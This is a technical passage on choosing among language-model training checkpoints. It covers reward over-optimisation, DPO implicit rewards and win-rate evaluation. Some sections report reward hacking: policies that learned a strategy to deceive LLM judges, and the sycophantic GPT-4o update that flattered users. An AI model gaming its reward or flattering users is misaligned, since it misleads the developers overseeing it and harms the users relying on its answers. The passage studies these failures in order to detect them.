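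The margins make the violations look less serious. In the image generation data, three models formed a cycle with win rates of 51%, 52% and 52%, so sampling error may well explain the cycle. The best model beat each of the seven others in 60% to 74% of votes. Gharat and colleagues classified the observed win rates without adjusting for random error, which can break strong stochastic transitivity even when the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

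A team that only has to choose one checkpoint needs to find one that beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), not a complete ranking, so cycles among the others don't matter. The team can rule out a checkpoint once any opponent clearly beats it, even if that opponent isn't the eventual winner. Gharat and colleagues show that the most efficient strategy concentrates on one such pair for each loser, or nine pairs instead of 45 for ten checkpoints. Because the team doesn't know the right pairs in advance, the researchers' algorithm estimates them from the results so far and stops when the evidence for one winner is strong enough.

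This approach fails if the leading checkpoints form a real cycle, because then no checkpoint beats all the others. To check that the cycle is real, the team should judge every pair in both orders and repeat the comparison on new prompts. If the cycle remains, the team can compare mean rewards, if it trusts the size of the score gaps, or treat the choice as a game and look for a mixture of checkpoints that no single checkpoint beats. It can also examine which prompts each checkpoint wins. In the opening example, A wrote the best letter, B planned the best weekend and C wrote the best poem, so the choice depends on what the product's users ask for most.

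## Selecting checkpoints by a measure that training has optimised

Training against a reward model can raise a checkpoint's mean reward by improving its answers or by adding more of whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model scores letters to landlords half a point too high whenever they cite a law. An early checkpoint rarely cites laws, so the error hardly affects its mean reward. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, and a late checkpoint may cite a law in every letter, relevant or not. Its letters then score half a point too high on average, which biases a comparison between the two in the late checkpoint's favour.

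Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, because the reward model makes the same error on letters it hasn't scored before. The reward model used in training is therefore the least reliable measure of late checkpoints, even if it ranks other models' answers well.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far the two kinds of improvement can diverge. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. Unlike a real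 development team, they could then check every result against true quality.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point by d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the fitted curves are

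best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d),

where α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. The second probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

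The proxy score keeps rising, and eventually does so roughly in proportion to d. The table shows five checkpoints from an imaginary reinforcement learning run with α = 1 and β = 0.5, in which the proxy score rises by 1.2 per unit of d.

| Checkpoint | KL from the start | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
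| 5 | 36 | 7.2 | 0.62 |

The gold score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, which is checkpoint 3 in this run. A team that saw only the proxy scores would choose checkpoint 5, the worst of the five, and could not tell from those scores that quality had peaked two checkpoints earlier.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the gap. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the expected gain in quality is a fixed fraction of the gain in proxy score:

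variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. This makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like those in the reward model's training data.

Proxies with more parameters or more training data led to higher gold scores, although training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave results close to chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to the reward didn't improve the gold score at a given KL from the initial policy. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A team that uses a KL penalty still has to find the best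 checkpoint.

A KL limit that is safe for one optimisation method can't be assumed safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the peak and to pass it.

### Later work on over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

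σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K the permitted KL, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Curves of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

Once K exceeds ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation can't raise this bound, because the preference data don't contain enough information about which answers are better. More data help only slowly. Doubling M raises the useful KL by about 0.7, and going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(ln M) by only 17%.

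The experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the policy's answers, but not long reinforcement learning runs. The value of p is also hard to estimate for a real chat model. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether to buy more data than for deciding when to stop training.

Training with DPO can cause a similar over-optimisation problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

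Some reward model errors can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers that it already writes often, because reinforcement learning makes them even more likely. A reward model that scores these answers too low can help the policy find better ones sooner. The proof covers a simplified policy answering a single prompt.

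The same error would distort a comparison of checkpoints. Because the reward model underrates mediocre answers, a checkpoint that writes many of them would look worse than it is.

Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on answers the starting policy almost never writes have little effect on training. But this guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues, so it offers little reassurance about late checkpoints. They developed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

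### Policies that deceive LLM judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better judges prevent this problem. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its grades. Some gave a grade immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote out an analysis, which they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

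With the judges that graded immediately, the results resembled those of 2022. Most policies eventually got the highest possible grade from the judge used in training, while their grades from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Ordinary accuracy tests were little help in predicting these results. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge than in the policies they produced.

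With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's grades also kept rising, but the researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge too. A team that used gpt-oss-120b as an independent check would have wrongly concluded that training was going well. The researchers inspected 100 answers from one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and all 100 used the same deceptive strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to counter the strategy didn't help.

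The researchers then tested this policy on Arena-Hard v2, which uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons against a much stronger baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table compares its results with those of other models, including a second policy that the researchers trained from the same starting model using a pairwise reasoning judge.

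| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-answer judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

The second policy also relied on a deceptive strategy. Its results include Arena-Hard's style control, so correcting for style did not expose the strategy. Policies trained from the other two starting models did worse on the benchmark, which suggests that a strategy that works on one judge doesn't always work on others.

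Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, and the training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b. These results therefore don't show how a judge from an unrelated model family would have scored the same answers. Newer judges may also detect this particular strategy, but a policy trained against one for long enough could learn to exploit a different weakness, so a better judge doesn't remove the need to read the answers.

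### The best of many variants

A measure can also lose its value when developers use it only to select models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how developers used Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025. They found 27 anonymous variants from Meta on the site in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. Developers could test many variants privately and release only the one with the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

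A short calculation shows how this inflates scores. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the true one by

standard error of one score × e(N),

where e(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27. For evenly matched models, the standard error after n votes without ties is about 174 × 2/√n Arena points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

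| Equal variants tested | Expected inflation, 1,000 votes each | Expected inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

The 27 variants are equally good, yet the highest-scoring one appears to be 22 points stronger than it is. This gap is larger than the one between the top two models on Arena's text ranking in October 2026.

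Singh and colleagues report larger gains from their simulation, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table's figure for that case is 14, but it falls to about 12 if a third of votes are ties that count as half a win. LMArena's estimate of the inflation from chance alone is therefore more realistic.

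Variants usually do differ in quality, however. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, equal to the standard error after 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then appear to be about 31 points above the average variant. Half of this lead is a real difference and half is luck. LMArena is right that fresh votes after release remove the half due to luck, but the real half remains, and a developer who could test only one variant doesn't get it. That half measures what Arena's voters prefer, so it may come partly from a style they favour.

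Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097.

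Developers can also train on data from Arena. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much the training would improve a model's score with human voters.

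A model's Arena score may belong to a different version from the one the public can use. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was an experimental version customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to its site.

Arena's April 2026 rules still allow private tests of several variants, but Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. Those votes serve the same purpose as retesting the best of several checkpoints on fresh prompts.

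### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Genuine user preferences can also mislead a developer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what the company's tests had shown before the release.

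The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspected that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It chose to follow the positive measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

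Thumbs ratings were part of the training reward and were also among the measures OpenAI uses in its A/B tests. To that extent, the test only measured whether training had raised the ratings it was meant to raise. OpenAI doesn't report how much weight the ratings had in the reward or the tests, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the failure.

Unlike the LLM judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the users were right about which answers they liked. Someone who is angry with a friend may prefer an answer that says the anger is justified, then regret following its advice a week later. Asking more users to rate single answers wouldn't have revealed this, so a team needs a separate test of whether the model agrees with users when it shouldn't.

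OpenAI has since added evaluations of sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgments. OpenAI's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users, and a small-scale test can miss a lot when the audience is that large.

### Keeping a measure out of training

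Developers recognised early that they needed measures independent of training. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tracked successive versions of its chat model with the reward models it had built for training, which was cheap enough to do often. As a check, the team watched for divergence between these scores and those of a more general reward model trained on public preference data. To compare its models with ChatGPT, it used GPT-4 as a judge, because its own reward models might favour the models they had helped train. Human evaluations then confirmed the results for major versions.

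More recently, Matrenok and colleagues compared their training method, QRPO, with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. They trained 225 models with each method and divided their prompts into training, validation and test sets. For each method, they picked the best model on the validation prompts and then measured its reward on the test prompts, so luck in choosing among so many models didn't inflate the final scores.

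However, all four methods used scores from one reward model, ArmoRM, in training, and ArmoRM also supplied the test scores, although the test prompts were new. The researchers therefore also calculated a length-controlled reward and tested the chosen models on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives their results for Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

| Method | ArmoRM reward | Length-controlled reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
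|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| DPO | 0.1491 | 0.1493 | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| REBEL | 0.1487 | 0.1488 | 37.8% | 39.5% |
| SimPO | 0.1539 | 0.1535 | 39.2% | 47.0% |
| QRPO | 0.1504 | 0.1556 | 65.6% | 49.8% |

Training improved the model on every measure, so there is no sign of severe over-optimisation. However, the best method depends on the measure: SimPO has the highest raw reward, and QRPO leads on the other three. In length-controlled reward, QRPO leads SimPO by 0.0021, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.0017 between QRPO's training runs. The length correction cuts QRPO's AlpacaEval lead over SimPO from 26 points to 3, so most of the raw lead seems to come from longer answers. Either the raw reward or the raw win rate would have been misleading on its own.

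A team with its own preference data can build a stricter procedure:

1. Before training starts, divide the preference data by prompt. Train one reward model on the first part for use in reinforcement learning, and another on the second part, from a different base model, for choosing checkpoints.
2. Score saved checkpoints with both reward models on the same new prompts, and plot both averages against the training step.
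3. Shortlist every checkpoint whose held-out reward is within the margin of error of the best one. If two look equally good, prefer the one with the lower KL.
4. Compare the shortlisted checkpoints with the released version, using an LLM judge from a model family that played no part in training, and check the results with and without a length correction.
5. Have people compare one or two finalists with the released version on fresh prompts.

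If the rule proposed by Aouad and colleagues holds, dividing the data so that each reward model is trained on 50,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 lowers the attainable gain by only about 3%. But the two reward models will still share some errors. If the annotators favoured long answers, both will have learned to favour them, whatever their base models. Using different annotators for each model's preference data would be a better safeguard.

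A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team adjusts its training settings twenty times to raise the held-out reward, it is optimising that reward too, although much more weakly than reinforcement learning would. The team should replace the held-out reward model or prompts from time to time, and keep the final human comparison out of all earlier decisions.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing checkpoints without a held-out measure, by averaging training rewards over only the recent questions about which the model was least certain. The results were mixed in tests on maths problems with models of up to one billion parameters. For example, when Qwen3 0.6B was trained on one dataset, the method chose checkpoints that solved 50.8% of the problems in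 a school competition, compared with 47.5% when choosing by average training reward and 52.5% when choosing by validation reward. For chat models, a more basic weakness is that the method still relies on the training reward. If the reward model overrates letters that cite laws, it will do so on difficult requests too.

People should also read answers during a training run, not only when it ends. If a flaw affects 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 will contain an example about 95% of the time. Readers need to see the user's request and the whole answer, but they shouldn't see the scores, because a high score could make a strange answer seem better than it is.

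### When disagreement should stop a release

Small disagreements between measures are normal, particularly when two checkpoints are close. The following patterns are more serious.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward rises while the held-out reward falls | Over-optimisation | Go back to the checkpoint with the highest held-out reward and test it |
| Both rewards rise, but people don't prefer the new checkpoint to the released one | Errors that both reward models share | Keep the released version and collect new human comparisons |
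| A judge's grades jump late in training | A new skill or a way to deceive the judge | Read answers from before and after the jump |
| A small model matches much stronger ones on a single benchmark | A weakness in the benchmark's judge | Use an unrelated judge and read the winning answers |
| Users prefer the new version, but expert testers object | A problem that ratings of single answers miss | Design a test for the problem before deciding |

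If grades jump late in training or a benchmark result is surprising, the team should stop the release until it has found the cause. Both occurred in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where grades from the gold judge improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose quickly. A jump like that may reflect real progress, and reading a few dozen answers is usually enough to find out.

For the other patterns, the team should decide in advance how large a disagreement must be before it acts. For example, it could stop training whenever the held-out reward is below its peak by more than the margin of error at two successive checkpoints. If it sets the threshold after seeing the results, it will be tempted to dismiss whichever measure would delay a launch, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts.

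The table can miss failures, because all the automatic measures may be wrong in the same direction. In the experiment with reasoning judges, the training and gold judges gave the policy high grades, and GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of a much stronger model. A team should therefore have people read a sample of answers before every release, even when the measures agree.

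## Comparing checkpoints that share no explicit objective

Suppose one group in a company trained checkpoint A with DPO on paid annotators' choices. Another group trained checkpoint B with DPO on users' choices, using a different reference model and a different penalty strength β. Neither run used a reward model, so the company has no common score for the two checkpoints. It can calculate an implicit reward from each checkpoint's probabilities, but it can't use these rewards to tell which checkpoint is better.

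### The implicit reward

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a checkpoint writes answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's probability of writing the same answer. For the RLHF objective and any reward r, Rafailov and colleagues give the best possible policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

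r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward. A developer calculates it by running the answer through both models and comparing the log-probabilities. The second term is a sum over every possible answer and depends on the unknown reward, but it cancels in DPO's loss.

The trained policy doesn't contain the missing term, β log Z(x). If someone adds a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, Z(x) changes to match and the best policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO in effect fixes each prompt's constant by convention, selecting the reward for which Z(x) equals 1. That reward depends on the reference model and β, so two checkpoints can have different prompt offsets even if they learned from the same preferences.

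In this invented example, a prompt has only two possible answers, a good letter with a true reward of 1 and a poor letter with a true reward of 0. Each of three checkpoints is the best possible policy for its own reference model and β.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model writes the good letter | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| β | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Checkpoint writes the good letter | 73% | 88% | 96% |
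| Implicit reward of the good letter | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Implicit reward of the poor letter | −0.62 | −0.72 | −0.93 |
| Difference between the letters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over the checkpoint's own letters | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The same good letter scores 0.38 with A and 0.07 with C. The difference between the two letters is 1 in every column, because all three checkpoints fit the same preferences exactly. Real training runs don't fit their data exactly, and in the opening case the data also differ. A difference of 1 would then not mean the same thing for paid annotators as for users.

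### Self-scoring measures distance

A checkpoint's average implicit reward on its own answers to a prompt is

Σ π(y|x) × β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = β × KL(π, π_ref),

where the sum runs over all answers. The right-hand side is simply the definition of KL divergence multiplied by β. Self-scoring therefore measures how far training has moved the checkpoint from its reference model. In the table, C writes the good letter most often but has the lowest self-score, because its reference model was already good.

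KL divergence is never negative, so any change from the reference model, even one for the worse, raises the self-score above zero. If someone had swapped the labels in A's training data, A would write the poor letter 73% of the time, and its self-score would still be 0.11.

Scoring the reference model's answers instead gives −β × KL(π_ref, π), which is never positive. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reports that implicit rewards can decline during training, depending on the choice of reference model. This identity helps explain why, and it means that a falling curve doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

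Letting one checkpoint score both sets of answers doesn't give a fair result either. Under A's implicit reward, A's average lead over B is

β × [KL(A, ref) − KL(B, ref) + KL(B, A)],

where ref is A's reference model. If A and B have moved equally far from it, the first two terms cancel. The third is positive unless A and B are identical, so A wins by its own measure. B would win by its own measure under the same condition.

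KL is still worth recording alongside a separate measure of quality. Rafailov and colleagues did this in an experiment where policies continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, tested each policy every 100 steps, and plotted the classifier's average score against KL. DPO had the highest score at every KL. The methods could be compared this way because the same classifier scored every policy.

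### Rewards recovered from a Q-function

Some methods learn a Q-function from preferences and then calculate a reward from it. For a chat model, which writes one token at a time, the Q-function gives the total future reward expected after choosing a particular token, assuming every later choice is the best possible. One such method, by Hejna and Sadigh, still needs a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that DPO doesn't need one, because the raw numbers that a language model converts into token probabilities already act as a Q-function.

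Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added. V(s) is the value of the best possible continuation from s. The Bellman equation splits the value of a token into its immediate reward and the value of what follows. With the KL penalty included, it reads

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′).

Rearranging it gives the reward of a single token. The best policy also satisfies β log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and combining the two equations gives

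β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

When we add this up over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel, and the value after the last token is zero. So the implicit reward of the answer is its total reward minus V(x), the value of the prompt before the model has written anything. V(x) equals β log Z(x), so the implicit reward is missing the same term that DPO leaves out.

Rewards for single tokens can vary even more without changing the best policy. For any function Φ of the text, you can add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every token's reward, where s and s′ are the text before and after the token, and the best policy stays the same. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also show that every language model is the best possible policy for some token-level reward. This is true even of a model trained only on recipes, so recovering a reward from a checkpoint is no evidence that its answers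 are good.

### Yardsticks from outside

To compare A and B, the company needs a measure that treats both the same way and doesn't depend on how either was trained. The main options rest on different assumptions.

| Measure | What must stay the same | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wins under one judge | Judge, instructions, prompts | The judge prefers what the company wants |
| Scores from an external reward model | Reward model, prompts | Its errors don't favour either checkpoint |
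| Scores from a third, frozen DPO model | That model, its reference model, β, prompts | As above, and its scores hold for unfamiliar wording |
| Checkable tasks | Tasks, grading script | Success on them reflects the quality that matters |
| Accuracy on held-out preferences | Pairs and labels | A checkpoint that ranks answers well also writes well |

An external reward model avoids the offset problem because the same network scores both checkpoints. Researchers can use tasks with checkable answers to test whether its scores still track quality. Schweisthal and colleagues had three language models answer 1,319 school maths problems 512 times each, then used a public reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N answers. As N grew, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell. However, they used the scores to select answers and didn't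 compare checkpoints.

Checkable tasks don't depend on a reward, a reference model or β, but a checkpoint can improve at them while getting worse at other tasks, such as writing letters to landlords.

A frozen DPO model C can also act as the common reward model. The average score that it gives to A's answers is

β × [KL(A, ref) − KL(A, C)],

where ref is now C's reference model. The score is high if A's answers are more probable under C than under that reference model. This is useful if C learned the right preferences, but a checkpoint can also gain by sharing C's favourite phrases.

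Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found evidence for this concern. They trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference data. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on new pairs of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated pairs. They did as well or better on maths and code. The researchers attribute the weakness to the implicit models' reliance on specific tokens, because raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that implicit rewards are also poorly calibrated for answers that the reference model would almost never write. If the company can choose, an ordinary reward model is safer for scoring two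 checkpoints with different writing styles.

### Ranking answers and writing them

Held-out preference accuracy seems to avoid all these difficulties. The company uses each checkpoint's implicit reward to rank the two answers in pairs that neither checkpoint was trained on, then counts how often the ranking agrees with the human label. Multiplying by β can't change which answer scores higher, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so the percentages for A and B are comparable.

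However, the test uses answers that someone else wrote, and Razin and colleagues show that it can reveal little about a checkpoint's own answers. They gave a one-billion-parameter model descriptions of graphs, which are networks of points connected by lines. The preferred answer to each prompt was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that didn't form one. On new graphs, the implicit reward model identified the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But the same model didn't produce a single correct route when it had to write them itself.

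They also prove that this can happen in general. The implicit reward can put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one by a margin δ while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ and β are both 0.1, the factor is 2.7. A model that used to write the correct answer once in a million attempts could then rank answers perfectly and still write it fewer than three times in a million.

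The gap between writing and judging may be smaller for chat answers than for Hamiltonian cycles, which are much harder to find than to check. But Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier work in which ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate for ordinary preference data too. The labels can also favour one checkpoint. If the held-out pairs come from the paid annotators who supplied A's training data, A has an advantage unrelated to how well it writes.

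Some direct methods need a different formula from DPO's. SimPO uses no reference model and defines the implicit reward as β times an answer's log-probability divided by its length. Applying DPO's formula to a SimPO checkpoint would rank answers by a reward that its training never used.

### The case for win rate as the basic quantity

Win rates under a common judge can compare two checkpoints without an implicit or explicit reward, however each was trained. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if preference data is the only evidence about quality, win rates and their variants are the only acceptable evaluations.

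Their argument builds on a general objective that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. The objective applies an increasing function h to p, the probability that the judge prefers a policy's answer to an opponent's, then averages over prompts and answers and subtracts the usual KL penalty. If h(p) is the log-odds of p and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the ordinary RLHF objective. If h(p) = p, it is the win rate minus the KL penalty.

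Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, rewards are hard to estimate when one answer nearly always wins. If the judge always prefers the same answer, no finite reward gap is large enough to match that preference. Large finite gaps are also hard to measure, because distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 requires distinguishing a 99.3% preference from a 99.8% one. Sriraman and Block note that the data needed to estimate Bradley-Terry rewards can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

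An ordinary win rate depends on a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues (2023) and Swamy and colleagues (2024) treat preference learning as a game between two policies, each scored by how often it beats the other. Raheja and Pochhi describe the solution as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues mention an older name for it, the von Neumann winner.

Such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle, provided that it can mix different answers at random. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Each checkpoint loses to another. But a system that uses A for 20% of requests, B for 20% and C for 60% wins exactly half its comparisons with each of the three. Against A, for instance, it wins

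0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 50%.

A has the highest average win rate against the other two, at 60%, but C gets the largest share of the mixture because it beats A. Few companies would want to answer users with a randomly chosen checkpoint, so the game is more useful for designing training methods than for choosing which checkpoint to release. If one checkpoint beats all the others, the game's solution is to use only that checkpoint.

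Zhang and Ranganath question whether this game is special. Its total payoff is constant, so one policy's gain is the other's loss, and they see no reason why learning from preferences must work that way.

Their experiments also give a practical reason to measure win rates whatever the training objective. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using many versions of the general objective and used a separate model as the judge. With one log-odds version, the win rate over the starting model was 69%, 42%, 49% and 69% at four increasing values of β from 0.001 to 1. No choice of h was consistently best. Optimisation success predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did, so even two checkpoints trained with the same objective need a direct test.

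### Judges, opponents and prompts

A win rate needs no hidden reward, but it depends on the judge's preferences instead, as Rafailov and colleagues found with summaries of Reddit posts. The opponent was a policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled at temperature zero. Both GPT-4 and people judged the summaries. GPT-4's simple prompt asked which summary covered the important points better, and its second prompt also asked which was more concise.

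| Summaries from | Wins, GPT-4 with simple instructions | Wins, GPT-4 also asked about conciseness | Wins, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO at temperature 1.0 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

All three judges put the rows in the same order, but DPO lost narrowly to its opponent with the simple instructions and won with the second set. The human figure for DPO comes from 272 responses, which gives a margin of error of about six points, and on samples of that size both GPT-4 figures are compatible with a draw. Rafailov and colleagues used the second set for their main results because it came closer to the human verdicts overall. That is a sensible reason, but it also shows that someone has to decide which judge is right before the win rate can settle a comparison.

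The same study shows how much a win rate depends on the prompts and the reference summaries. DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and PPO won 57%, both at temperature zero. The same two policies won 36% and 26% against the summaries supplied with news articles. DPO scored higher than PPO in both tests, but the win rates in one could not have been predicted from those in the other.

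### When people disagree

A win rate of 60% can mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers A, or that 60% of people strongly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations that choose among six models, a to f, to show how much pairwise votes can leave out.

Two populations each rank six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second consists of ten equal groups with different rankings, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same ranking, from a to f. The top three models, a, b and c, include everyone's favourite in the second population, but they are the three that 40%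 of people in the first like least.

More pairwise votes of the same kind would never reveal the difference, but asking each person to rank a, b and f would, because 40% of the first population would put f first and nobody in the second would. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* shows more generally that, with limited data from each person, pairwise choices can't determine how preferences are distributed, however many people take part, while rankings of three or more answers can.

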